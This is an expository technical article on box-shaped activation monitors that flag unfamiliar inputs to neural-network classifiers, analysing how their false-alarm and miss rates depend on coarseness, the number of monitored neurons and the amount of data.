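# Coarseness of activation abstractions and the curse of dimensionality

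## Activation monitors, their two errors and the meaning of coarseness

An activation monitor is a program that runs beside a trained neural network and warns when the network receives an input unlike its training data. After training, the designer feeds the training data through the network again, records the values of some of its internal units, and stores a simply described set that contains all of these values. At runtime, the monitor raises a warning if the values for a new input lie outside that set, and otherwise accepts the network's answer.

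Classifiers need such a check because a network trained on ten classes of image assigns every image to one of the ten, even when none fits. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) gives the example of a scooter that a network labels as a car. The network's confidence is a limited guide because ordinary training does nothing to lower it on unfamiliar inputs. These inputs also take many forms. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, includes novel inputs, random noise, drifted data and deliberate attacks in "out-of-distribution" data.

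The main design decision is how much the stored set should contain beyond the recorded values. A coarser set rejects fewer inputs of a familiar kind but lets more novel ones through. The decision gets harder as the number of monitored units grows, because of the curse of dimensionality. Richard Bellman coined that phrase, which now covers several effects that make data sparse and volumes misleading as the number of coordinates increases. If the range of a single coordinate is divided into ten cells, 60,000 data points fill them easily. With forty coordinates there are 10⁴⁰ cells, and the same points leave practically all of them empty. These figures are realistic, since the training set of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 images, and researchers have monitored a forty-unit layer of a network trained on it. The cell count overstates the difficulty when coordinates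 vary together, as they often do.

### Layers, neurons and activation vectors

A neural network computes its answer in stages called layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer consists of neurons, and each neuron produces one number. It multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. This function is usually ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. In a classifier, the last layer has one neuron per class, and the network predicts the class whose neuron has the largest value. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

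For any one input, the values of the monitored neurons form a list called the activation vector. With d monitored neurons, this vector is a point in a d-dimensional space, the activation space. Designers mostly monitor layers near the output. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) justifies this choice with an explicit assumption that these layers carry high-level information and that their values are similar for inputs of the same class and different for inputs of different classes. Monitoring depends on this assumption because, if a novel input produces the same activation vector as a familiar one, no set in activation space can separate the two, whatever its shape.

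### A box monitor, step by step

An abstraction, in this field, is a simply described set that contains all the activation vectors recorded in training, and usually more. The abstraction that Henzinger and colleagues use is a box, which gives each monitored neuron one interval, from its smallest to its largest recorded value. They explain the construction with a toy network small enough to work through by hand. It has two input numbers, a and b, and the monitor watches two neurons:

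v₁ = max(0, −0.2a + 0.8b)

v₂ = max(0, 0.3a + 0.6b)

There are nine training inputs in two classes, which we can call A and B.

| Input (a, b) | Class | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | A | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| (0.5, 0.6) | A | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | A | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| (0.2, 0.7) | A | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| (0.7, 0.2) | B | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| (0.6, 0.2) | B | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| (0.7, 0.1) | B | 0 | 0.27 |
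| (0.8, 0.1) | B | 0 | 0.30 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | B | 0 | 0.39 |

The designer runs the training inputs through the network and keeps the activation vectors of those that the network classifies correctly. Henzinger and colleagues found that leaving out the misclassified ones reduced misses. The designer then groups the vectors by class. Each class can also be split into several clusters with a box each, but the toy example uses one box per class. For each class, the minimum and maximum activation of each neuron give the interval for that neuron. Class A gets the interval [0.30, 0.52] for neuron 1 and [0.45, 0.51] for neuron 2. Class B gets [0, 0.04] and [0.27, 0.39].

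A box over d neurons requires storing only 2d numbers, however large the training set, and testing a vector takes at most 2d comparisons. This low use of memory and computation is the main advantage of boxes over more complex shapes.

At runtime the network predicts a class for the new input, and the monitor compares the activation vector only with the box of that class. Suppose the input is (0.45, 0.6) and the network predicts A. The activation vector is (0.39, 0.495), both values lie in their intervals, and the monitor accepts the input. Now suppose the input is (0.6, 0.6) and the network again predicts A. The vector is (0.36, 0.54), so neuron 2 exceeds its upper limit of 0.51. A single violation is enough for rejection, so the monitor rejects the input, even though it differs from the training input (0.5, 0.6) by only 0.1 in one coordinate. If the input belongs to class A, the warning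 is false.

The opposite error is just as easy to produce. The input (10, −4.4) is far from the training data, whose coordinates all lie between 0.1 and 0.9, but its activation vector is (0, 0.36), well within class B's limits. If the network predicts B, the monitor accepts the input, because ReLU has turned neuron 1's weighted sum of −5.52 into an ordinary-looking zero. A monitor that read the sums before ReLU would have recorded the interval [−0.08, 0.04] for this neuron and caught the input. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) read the values before ReLU in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, though most of the geometry is the same either way.

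Each box contains every vector that went into it, so the monitor never rejects an input that helped to build it. The designer therefore needs fresh data, not the training data, to estimate how often the monitor will reject familiar inputs in use.

Before researchers tried boxes for this purpose, Cheng and colleagues reduced each neuron to a single bit, which is 1 if the neuron's value is above zero (on) and 0 otherwise (off). The resulting string of bits is the activation pattern. For each class, their monitor stores the patterns of correctly classified training inputs. In the toy example, all four inputs of class A have the pattern 11. Three inputs of class B have the pattern 01, but the other two have 11, so the bits alone cannot distinguish those two from class A, although the boxes separate them easily. There are 2ᵈ possible patterns for d neurons. The designer can loosen the monitor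 by also accepting patterns that differ from a stored one in a few bits.

### False alarms and misses

A known input comes from the training distribution, and a novel input comes from outside it, for example from a class absent from the training data. The false-alarm rate is the share of known inputs that the monitor rejects, and the miss rate is the share of novel inputs that it accepts.

The false-alarm rate is easier to measure than the miss rate. To measure false alarms, the designer can hold back some of the original data and count how many of those inputs the monitor rejects. Misses are harder to measure because nobody has collected the novel inputs that matter, so experimenters use stand-ins. Henzinger and colleagues trained each network on some of the classes in a dataset and treated the remaining classes as novel. Others use images from a different dataset.

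The choice of dataset to stand in for novel inputs can affect the estimated miss rate more than the number of images does. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark with 655 novel images, notes that if the true miss rate is p, the estimate from n images has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is at most 1.95 percentage points for 655 images. It reports that estimates from random subsets of that size varied with a standard deviation of 1.39 to 1.80 points within each dataset it compared, while the spread between datasets was 12.7 to 16.4 points. A miss rate therefore describes a monitor's performance on a particular collection of novel inputs and may not carry over to another.

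Some researchers score monitors by whether the network's prediction was correct, instead of by where the input came from. Henzinger and colleagues, for example, count rejecting a correct prediction as a false alarm and accepting a wrong one as a miss. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, argue that this is the only proper way to judge a monitor that reads a network's internal values, because an unusual internal value may come from an unusual input or from the network misreading an ordinary one. The two criteria agree on inputs from an unseen class, since every prediction on them is wrong. They differ on known inputs that the network misclassifies, where a rejection is a false alarm when scored by origin but a success when scored by correctness.

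The gap between the two false-alarm rates is small when the network is accurate. On MNIST, the basic pattern monitor of Cheng and colleagues rejected 7.66% of the validation images, and the network had misclassified 10.70% of the rejected ones. The false-alarm rate is therefore 7.66% by origin and about 6.9% of the correctly classified images by correctness. The two rates could differ widely for a network that misclassifies a fifth of its inputs. Published error rates can also differ in their denominators. The charts of Henzinger and colleagues show both errors as percentages of all test inputs, known and novel together.

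A more serious source of confusion is FPR95 (also written FPR@95), the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, which most benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection report. It is usually a miss rate, but a reader who thinks of a warning as a positive result will take it for a false-alarm rate. *OpenOOD* (2022), a standard benchmark suite, counts known inputs as the positive class, so a "false positive" is a novel input that the detector accepts. FPR95 is then the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold lets through 95% of known inputs, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5%.

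Not all papers define FPR95 this way, however. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey, does, but it notes that other studies fix the detection rate for novel inputs at 95% and report the share of known inputs that the detector rejects. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, follows this second definition, so its FPR95 is a false-alarm rate. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), on medical images, declares novel inputs to be the positive class but still sets the threshold at 95% of known data. Readers can be sure what an FPR95 figure means only by checking which group the paper fixes at 95%.

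Under either convention, low values are good, and a detector with no information scores about 95% because it treats the two groups alike. The graph survey tested eight detectors on artificial data with four kinds of shift. For three of the four, the detectors accepted roughly 94% to 96% of the novel items. They were vacuous at that threshold because they accepted nearly every input, including novel ones.

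A plain box has no FPR95 because its output is only yes or no, with no threshold to adjust until 95% of known inputs pass. The data and the neurons determine its false-alarm rate. To compare boxes with other detectors, one must first make them adjustable, for instance by counting violations or stretching the intervals.

### What "coarser" means

Strictly, one abstraction is coarser than another if it contains the other, and so accepts everything the other accepts. Writers on monitors also use "coarse" loosely, for a set that seems large or lets too much through. For two boxes over the same neurons, one is coarser exactly when each of its intervals contains the other's interval for the same neuron. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) defines a "sub-box" in these terms.

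By definition, moving to a coarser abstraction can turn rejections into acceptances but never the reverse. Whatever the data, the false-alarm rate therefore cannot rise and the miss rate cannot fall.

Boxes and the idea of ranking abstractions by inclusion both came to monitoring from program analysis, where boxes describe the values that a program's variables may take. *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains* defines an abstract domain to include a partial order, which represents which of two descriptions is more precise. *Analyzing the Analyzers* (2026) shows how to test for inclusion by counting. Its example compares a box with an octagon, which is a box with some diagonal cuts, as descriptions of the same set of program states. Both admit the same 13 states outside the set, and the box admits 9 more that the octagon excludes. The octagon admits none that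 the box excludes, so the box is coarser. If each shape had admitted states that the other excluded, neither would have been coarser.

That last situation is common, because inclusion is only a partial order. In the toy example, the smallest disc around the four vectors of class A has its centre at (0.41, 0.465) and a radius of 0.111. The point (0.41, 0.56) lies in the disc but outside the box, whose upper limit for neuron 2 is 0.51. The box's corner at (0.30, 0.51) lies outside the disc. So neither set is coarser than the other, although the disc has almost three times the area. The same is true of a monitor that checks only neuron 1 and one that checks only neuron 2. For such pairs, we can't predict from the definition which monitor will raise more false alarms and have to find out by experiment.

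Every abstraction lies between two extremes. The coarsest is the whole activation space, which accepts every input and so has no false alarms but a miss rate of 100%. The tightest is the list of training vectors. A new input almost never reproduces a recorded vector exactly, so the list rejects nearly all new inputs, familiar as well as novel. Neither extreme is useful as a monitor. Cheng and colleagues call for a set that is "abstract enough, but not too abstract", which describes the problem but doesn't give a method for solving it.

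The box of minima and maxima lies between these extremes. It is the tightest box that contains the training vectors, so any other box around them is coarser. More data can only widen it because, as Wu and colleagues note, the box of a subset is a sub-box of the box of the full set. Henzinger and colleagues call an abstraction converged when no further input from a known class can enlarge it. A correct prediction on a known class then never triggers a warning. In practice nobody can confirm that a box has converged, because the next input from a known class might set a new maximum.

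### Volume and acceptance are different things

It is tempting to measure coarseness by volume, and there are good practical reasons for doing so. Volume gives a number for every set, including pairs that inclusion cannot order. *Computing Abstract Distances in Logic Programs* (2019) describes earlier work that compares abstractions by the size of the sets they stand for. Wu and colleagues do something similar for monitors with a measure they call clustering coverage. They cut each side of the overall box into as many equal parts as there are data points, and count the cells that the smaller boxes touch. In their example five points in a plane give 25 cells. After the points are split into two clusters, one cluster's box touches 4 cells and the other's touches 3, for a coverage of 7/25, or 0.28. (The two boxes really fill only 12.5% of the area; a cell counts in full even if a box touches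 only part of it.)

A measure like this helps in judging how much blank space a division into clusters has removed from one set of vectors, but it can be badly misleading as a measure of what a monitor accepts. Yahiaoui and colleagues usefully give separate notation to the box, which is a set of activation vectors, and the accepted region, which is the set of inputs whose vectors land in the box. The box's volume can mislead because both error rates depend on the accepted region.

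The simplest demonstration is to multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, which leaves the function the network computes unchanged. The neuron's recorded interval becomes ten times as long, so the box has ten times the volume, but the monitor accepts exactly the same inputs. Rescaling forty neurons this way multiplies the volume by 10⁴⁰ without changing either error rate.

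The toy network shows another kind of discrepancy, in which the smaller box accepts the larger region of inputs. Class A's box has an area of 0.0132, and the inputs that land in it form a parallelogram with an area of about 0.037. Class B's box has an area of only 0.0048, but the inputs that land in it form an unbounded strip, because neuron 1 is zero for every input with b below a/4. The far-away input (10, −4.4) lies in this strip.

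The error rates are shares of inputs, so they depend on where inputs occur as well as on the accepted region. If a and b are brightness values between 0 and 1, the infinite part of the strip does not affect the error rates, because no input falls there. A coarser set contains the finer one, so it has at least as much volume and accepts at least as large a share of any population of inputs. But a set that has a larger volume than another, or accepts a larger share of one test set, does not necessarily contain the other.

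### Adding one neuron to a box

We can also use inclusion to see what happens when the designer adds a neuron to the monitor. We can compare boxes over different numbers of neurons by giving each unmonitored neuron the interval from −∞ to +∞. Henzinger and colleagues use this approach to fit a simple confidence threshold into their framework, as a box that constrains a single output and leaves the others free.

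Let S be the set of monitored neurons, and let [lᵢ, uᵢ] be the interval of neuron i, from the smallest to the largest value in a fixed set of training vectors. The monitor accepts an input x if lᵢ ≤ vᵢ(x) ≤ uᵢ for every i in S. Write Acc(S) for the set of inputs that it accepts. Now add a neuron j. The old intervals do not change, because each depends only on the recorded values of its own neuron. Hence

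Acc(S ∪ {j}) = Acc(S) ∩ {x : lⱼ ≤ vⱼ(x) ≤ uⱼ},

and this set is contained in Acc(S). Whatever share of known inputs the old monitor accepted, the new one accepts the same share or less, so the false-alarm rate can only rise or stay the same. The identical argument applied to novel inputs shows that the miss rate can only fall or stay the same. With one box per class the proof goes through class by class, since the monitor has no influence on which class the network predicts.

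The proof also shows that adding neuron j raises the false-alarm rate by the share of known inputs for which j is the only neuron in violation, and lowers the miss rate by the corresponding share of novel inputs. A neuron that duplicates one already in the monitor changes neither rate. In the toy example, a monitor for class A that watches only neuron 1 accepts both (0.6, 0.6) and (2, 0.9), whose values at that neuron are 0.36 and 0.32. Adding neuron 2, which has an upper limit of 0.51, rejects both because their values there are 0.54 and 1.14, although the designer presumably wants to reject only (2, 0.9).

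The same logic applies whenever an input has to pass several checks. Dario and colleagues tested three checks on a network that finds runways in images taken during landing: a box monitor on the network's last layer, a check on the aircraft's position and attitude, and a check on simple image properties such as brightness. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. By itself, the box monitor caught about 20% of the images the network got wrong and rejected about 8% of those it got right. All three checks together caught 48% of the images it got wrong but rejected 39% of those it got right, which Dario and colleagues consider too much for a safety-critical system. Inclusion guaranteed that both figures would rise, but it could not be used to predict such a large increase in wrongly rejected images.

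The result assumes a box with fixed data and fixed intervals, and designers routinely break these conditions. If the designer clusters the vectors again after adding the neuron, the new boxes need not fit inside the old ones. The result can also fail if the designer divides each vector by its length, as Yahiaoui and colleagues do with some of their measurements, because adding a coordinate then changes all the others. It doesn't apply to a monitor whose threshold the designer resets after each added neuron to keep false alarms at 5%. In most benchmarks FPR95 includes that adjustment, so it may rise or fall as the number of neurons grows.

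## How a box's false alarms grow with the number of neurons

Adding a neuron to a box monitor either raises the monitor's false-alarm rate or leaves it unchanged. The size of the increase follows from a counting argument that doesn't require knowing how the neurons' values are distributed.

### From one neuron to many

A box over a single neuron is the interval from the smallest to the largest of the n values the designer has recorded. A new known input produces one more value. We assume that the values are continuous, so that no two are equal, and exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 values is equally likely. (Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.) The new value lies outside the interval only if it is the smallest or the largest of the n + 1, and each has probability 1/(n + 1). The false-alarm rate is therefore 2/(n + 1), or 0.04% for 5,000 recorded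 values, whatever the distribution. This is an average over all the training samples the designer might have drawn, and a particular box can have a higher or lower rate.

With d neurons, a known input causes 2d/(n + 1) violations on average, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The monitor rejects every input that causes at least one violation, and the share of such inputs cannot exceed the average number of violations per input. Hence

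false-alarm rate ≤ 2d/(n + 1),

however the neurons depend on one another. If they are independent, a known input passes all d checks with probability ((n − 1)/(n + 1))ᵈ, and so

false-alarm rate = 1 − ((n − 1)/(n + 1))ᵈ.

The table applies both formulas to sizes that occur in practice, with one box per class. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet is a larger collection with 1,000 classes. The layer just before the output has 512 neurons in ResNet-18 and 2,048 in ResNet-50, two common image classifiers.

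| Vectors per class (n) | Neurons (d) | Dataset with classes of this size | Upper bound | Rate if neurons are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 40 | MNIST | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 5,000 | 512 | CIFAR-10 | 20.5% | 18.5% |
| 500 | 512 | CIFAR-100 | above 100% | 87% |
| 1,300 | 2,048 | ImageNet | above 100% | 96% |

These figures are calculated as if neurons were independent, which real neurons are not. They still show how a check that almost never fails for one neuron can fail for nearly every input when a monitor applies it to a whole layer. *DeepGauge* (2018), a set of criteria for testing neural networks, also takes each neuron's range from the training data, and assumes that test inputs resembling those data will rarely leave it. That is right for a single neuron, but in the CIFAR-100 row a known input would on average leave the recorded ranges of two neurons.

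In these formulas, n is the number of vectors used to build one box, so the number of classes matters as much as the number of neurons. With C classes and N training vectors in total, the bound averaged over classes is just under 2dC/N if new inputs are spread across the classes in the same proportions as the training vectors. This holds even if the classes differ in size. Splitting a class into clusters has a similar effect, since it leaves fewer vectors for each box. The German traffic-sign dataset that Henzinger and colleagues used has 39,209 training images in 43 classes, or about 912 per class, and the last hidden layer of their network for it had 84 neurons. That gives a bound of 18% for this layer alone, compared with 1.3% for the 40-neuron layer on MNIST. They found that the traffic-sign classes had too few images for the boxes to stabilize, and enlarged those boxes by 10%.

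More data lowers the rate only because the limits are the most extreme recorded values. *RangeAD* (2026) instead sets the limits at quantiles, for example cutting off the outermost 1% or 0.1% of the recorded values. Roughly the same share of known inputs then falls outside each interval however large n is, so such a monitor has to allow some violations.

### Neurons that move together

If every neuron is an increasing function of the same underlying quantity, an input that exceeds one neuron's upper limit exceeds them all. With 512 neurons and 5,000 vectors, the average is still 0.2 violations per known input, but two inputs in 5,001 cause 512 violations each and the others cause none. The false-alarm rate is therefore 2/(n + 1), or 0.04%, instead of 18.5%.

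An exact formula covers the cases between full independence and full dependence. Suppose we remove each of n + 1 exchangeable vectors in turn and check it against the box around the other n. The removed vector falls outside if it has the smallest or largest value of some neuron among all n + 1 vectors, and so sets at least one of the 2d limits. If K is the number of such vectors, the false-alarm rate is the average of K divided by n + 1, because each vector is equally likely to be the new one.

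In the toy example, three of the four class A vectors set the limits of the box. The vector (0.30, 0.45) has the minimum for both neurons, (0.38, 0.51) has the maximum for neuron 2, and (0.52, 0.48) has the maximum for neuron 1. If any one of these three were left out, the box around the other three vectors would reject it. If (0.40, 0.48) were left out, the box would still accept it. So K is 3, although the box has four limits.

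K can range from 2 to 2d. In the independent case with 512 neurons and 5,000 vectors, about 926 different vectors hold the 1,024 limits, which gives the 18.5% in the table. When the rate is low, we can read K/2 as the effective number of independent neurons.

Counting the training vectors that set the box's limits needs no new data. The count is useful because the box never rejects its own training vectors, so its rejection rate on them is uninformative. In *Learning by Compression*, Garatti and Campi (2026) prove a bound on the true error for a broad family of learning rules. If k of the N examples are enough to reconstruct the result, and the result fits all the others, then the true error is at most k/N plus a margin of order 1/√N, with any chosen confidence. A box satisfies their condition because a vector inside it does not change which vectors set the limits.

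The explicit margin in their proof is 8.5 percentage points for N = 5,000 and 95% confidence, which is too wide to help much here. An older bound they quote is tighter at this size. If only 100 of the 5,000 vectors set all 1,024 limits, k/N is 2% and, by the older bound, the false-alarm rate is below about 5.2%.

Ordinary correlation between neurons is a poor guide to K, because only extreme values matter. If two normally distributed neurons have a correlation of 0.5 and each exceeds its upper limit on one known input in 5,000, an input that puts one neuron over its limit also puts the other over only about 3% of the time. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the figure is just under 40%. A layer with highly correlated neurons can therefore produce false alarms almost as if its neurons were independent.

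The saving is large when many neurons depend on very few quantities. Suppose that the weighted sums of all 512 neurons are linear combinations of two normally distributed quantities. The vectors then lie in a plane, and only the corners of their convex hull, the smallest convex set around them, can set the box's limits. Garatti and Campi cite a result by Rényi and Sulanke that the number of corners grows only as √(ln N) for N such points. For 5,000 points there are about 15 corners, so the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.3% however many neurons the designer monitors. Applying ReLU afterwards cannot add violations, since it never reverses the order of two values.

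This advantage shrinks as the number of underlying quantities grows. For N points spread evenly through an r-dimensional ball, the number of corners grows as N to the power (r − 1)/(r + 1), which is N^0.6 for four dimensions and N^0.82 for ten. The number of dimensions that a real layer's vectors occupy has to be measured.

### How much data guarantees a low rate

Since 2d/(n + 1) is an average, a designer may want assurance about the one box actually built. A sufficient condition for a false-alarm rate below ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, is

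n ≥ (2d/ε) ln(2d/δ).

Devonport and Arcak (2019) prove this in *Data-Driven Reachable Set Computation using Adaptive Gaussian Process Classification* for boxes around the simulated states of a control system. A box over d quantities has 2d faces. For each face, the proof takes the outermost slice of the distribution on that side, with a probability of ε/2d. If every slice contains at least one recorded vector, the box extends into all of them, and the probability left outside is at most 2d × ε/2d = ε. A given slice is empty with probability (1 − ε/2d)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nε/2d). The probability that at least one of the 2d slices is empty is therefore at most 2d·e^(−nε/2d), which falls to δ when n reaches the stated size.

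For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 59,000 vectors for 40 neurons and about a million for 512. With one box per class, each class needs that many. Devonport and Arcak applied the formula to a powered leg brace that helps its wearer stand up. With 18 quantities, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, they needed 7,554 simulated movements. *GenCtrl* (2026) adapts the same theorem to estimate which outputs a generative model can reach.

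The argument comes from a standard introductory example in learning theory. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of class notes, presents a version from a textbook by Kearns and Vazirani. A learner sees points in a plane, each labeled as inside or outside an unknown rectangle, and guesses the smallest rectangle around the inside points. The learner needs at most (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples, which is the formula above with d = 2.

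In that example, the guess always lies within the true rectangle, so the learner never accepts a point outside it. A monitor, however, can accept novel inputs, because their activation vectors can fall in the region that known inputs occupy. The mathematics therefore applies to a monitor's false alarms but doesn't limit its misses.

The face-by-face argument requires more data than necessary. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) states that the optimal sample size grows as (V + ln(1/δ))/ε, where V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of sets is. For boxes V equals 2d, so the extra factor of ln(2d) disappears. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves an error bound of this optimal order, (21V + 16 ln(3/δ))/n, but its constants are so large that the face-by-face formula requires less data until d exceeds 30 million. *Safe and High-Performance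 Learning of Model Predicitve Control using Kernel-Based Interpolation* (2024) uses a much more practical sample size for boxes, (1/ε)(e/(e − 1))(2d + ln(1/δ)).

The scenario approach, a branch of optimisation theory, gives lower figures still. It treats each random sample as a constraint, finds the best solution that satisfies all of them, and asks how likely a new sample is to violate that solution. Fitting a box is a problem of this type: choose 2d limits that make the total length of the intervals as small as possible while containing every recorded vector. For a convex problem with D variables, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, prove that the violation probability V satisfies

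P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(n, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to D − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The right-hand side is the probability that fewer than D of n random points land in a region of probability ε. For a box, D = 2d.

The table compares the number of vectors that each result requires for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

| Result | d = 40 | d = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Face-by-face argument (Devonport and Arcak) | 59,000 | 1,017,000 |
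| Optimal order, large constants (*Refined Error Bounds*) | 175,000 | 2,157,000 |
| (1/ε)(e/(e − 1))(2d + ln(1/δ)) | 13,100 | 162,000 |
| Binomial sum (Campi and Garatti) | 9,500 | 108,000 |

The binomial sum is exact when exactly D samples always determine the solution. This holds for a box over one neuron, where one value is always the minimum and another the maximum. For boxes over more neurons, the sum is only an upper bound, because one vector can set several of the box's limits.

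*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) gives a similar bound on the average violation probability, which is at most D/(n + 1), or 2d/(n + 1) for a box. The paper derives the bound from conformal prediction, a method that ranks a new observation among earlier ones, essentially as the single-neuron argument above does. For 512 neurons, bounding the average at 1% takes about 102,000 vectors. Bounding the violation probability itself at 1% with 95% confidence takes only about 5% more.

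Statisticians reached the same numbers through tolerance regions, sets built from a sample to contain a required share of a population with a stated confidence. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* describes a construction for several dependent outputs. In the simplest version, the analyst takes the smallest and largest values of the first output as limits, discards the two samples that hold them, and repeats the step for the next output with the remaining samples. With n samples and d outputs, for any continuous joint distribution of the outputs, the share of the population outside the region follows a beta distribution with parameters 2d and n − 2d + 1, and its mean is 2d/(n + 1).

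The box of minima and maxima uses all n vectors for every neuron, so it contains this region and its false-alarm rate is no higher. The difference between the two rates depends on how often one vector sets several limits. *Multivariate spacings based on data depth* (2008) proves that coverage is also beta-distributed for regions whose shape follows the data.

### Where the assumptions fail

ReLU neurons break the assumption that values are continuous, since all negative sums become zero. Once a recorded value is zero, no new value can fall below the lower limit. If a neuron is off for one in a thousand known inputs of a class, the probability that 5,000 recorded vectors include a zero is above 99%. For such neurons, only the upper limit can produce false alarms, at a rate of at most 1/(n + 1) each. The bound for the box drops to d/(n + 1), and the independent rates for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100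 and ImageNet in the first table drop to 9.7%, 64% and 79%. Ties can only lower the rate, so the original upper bound remains valid.

ResNets don't get the full benefit because they average each ReLU output over many positions in the image before the final layer, and the average is zero only if every one of those outputs is zero. Monitors that use the sums before ReLU, like that of Yahiaoui and colleagues, can still have violations below the lower bound as well as above the upper bound.

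The failure of exchangeability is more serious. Training fits the network's weights to the same inputs whose vectors the designer then records, so a new input is not exchangeable with them. The difference can be large, as Henzinger and colleagues' accuracy figures show. On CIFAR-10, their networks classified 99% of the training images correctly but only 71% to 95% of the test images, depending on the number of classes. On MNIST, both accuracies were 99%.

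A small difference between training and new inputs has a large effect because the limits lie far out in the tails. Suppose each neuron's values are normally distributed, with a standard deviation 10% larger on new inputs than on training inputs. With 5,000 recorded vectors, new inputs then cross each limit about three times as often, and the false-alarm rate for 512 independent neurons rises from 18.5% to about 46%. So 2d/(n + 1) is not a guaranteed upper bound on the false-alarm rate of a box built from training data. The difference could also lower the rate if training pushed some activations to values that new inputs seldom reach.

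The designer can restore the guarantee by recording vectors from m known inputs per class that played no part in training. The box can still include the training vectors, because a box around both sets contains the box around the new set alone and so raises no more false alarms. Its false-alarm rate is at most 2d/(m + 1). With 40 neurons and 1,000 such inputs per class, the rate is guaranteed to be at most 8%, although it may be much lower.

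The traffic-sign training images come in series of about thirty shots of the same sign, so the 912 images of an average class show only about thirty signs. For a sign the network has never seen, the effective n is therefore somewhere between 30 and 912. Testing on held-out images from the same series would not reveal this smaller n, because they resemble the recorded images too closely.

Leaving misclassified inputs out of the box weakens the argument less. The designer applies the same test to every input, so correctly classified new inputs can still be exchangeable with the correctly classified recorded ones. The bound then holds for correct predictions, where n is the number of vectors in the box. It doesn't cover known inputs that the network misclassifies, which the monitor compares with the box of the wrong class. If the network is 95% accurate and the monitor rejects every misclassified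 input, these inputs add 5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate by origin. Wu and colleagues keep the vectors of misclassified inputs but store them in a separate set of boxes for the class that the network wrongly predicted.

### Can a box converge?

A converged abstraction, which no further known input can enlarge, raises no false warnings. Henzinger and colleagues conclude that any false warning means more training data is needed.

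With continuous values, however, a box never converges. After n vectors, the average probability that the next one enlarges a neuron's interval is 2/(n + 1), which is positive for every n. Enlargements become rarer, but going from n to 2n vectors still produces an average of about 1.4 enlargements per interval (2 ln 2), whether n is a thousand or a million. For a box over 40 neurons, every doubling of the data produces about 55 interval enlargements.

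The lower limit of a ReLU neuron cannot move once it is zero. Each neuron's upper limit also has a maximum, because the number of possible digital images is finite, but a box reaches all these maxima only if the training data include, for each neuron, an input that produces its maximum.

A more realistic aim is a false-alarm rate below some small ε. Guaranteeing that in advance takes the large samples calculated above, but checking a finished box takes far fewer inputs, and how many it takes does not depend on the number of neurons. If the box accepts all of 299 fresh, independently drawn known inputs of a class, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate for that class is below 1%, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%.

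Henzinger and colleagues instead simulated convergence by adding the test images of the known classes to the data used to build the boxes, then running the monitor on the same test set. The false warnings necessarily disappeared, because the boxes now included those images. Detection of novel inputs often barely changed. But on MNIST the test images add only a sixth to the data, which causes an average of about 0.3 enlargements per interval, so the experiment doesn't show how much detection would suffer with far more data.

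The loss in detection could be considerable. For a normally distributed neuron, the box's upper limit lies on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean after 1,000 recorded values, and about 4.9 after a million. Suppose the neuron's values for some novel inputs centre on 4 standard deviations above the mean, with the same spread. The additional data reduce the neuron's false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.0002%, but they also reduce the share of these novel inputs that the box rejects at this neuron from about 78% to about 19%.

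Even a box that had truly converged could miss novel inputs far from the training data. For example, more data from class B would never make the toy monitor reject the input (10, −4.4). Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a vector inside the box does not prove the input belongs to the class, and suggest running another novelty detector alongside the monitor.

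## Empty space inside boxes and the cost of tighter shapes

A box checks each neuron separately, so it accepts every combination of values that individually lie within their limits. Most of these combinations resemble nothing in the training data, so a box can contain large regions without any recorded vector. It can also reject many familiar inputs, because one value outside its limits is enough to reject an input.

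### How empty a box is

Consider a ball that just touches every face of a box with equal sides. For an even number of dimensions d, the ball's share of the box's volume is

π^(d/2) / (2ᵈ · (d/2)!),

which is 79% for 2 dimensions, 0.25% for 10 and about 3 × 10⁻²¹ for 40.

The distances explain the collapse. Suppose every side runs from −1 to 1. The faces are at distance 1 from the centre in any number of dimensions, but the corners are at distance √d, which is 6.3 in forty dimensions. If we pick a point uniformly at random from the box, each coordinate adds 1/3 on average to the squared distance from the centre, so in forty dimensions the squared distance averages 13.3, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Every point in the ball has a squared distance of at most 1. Most of the box's volume also lies close to the faces. If we cut off the outermost 5% at both ends of every interval, only 0.9⁴⁰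 of the box remains, or 1.5%.

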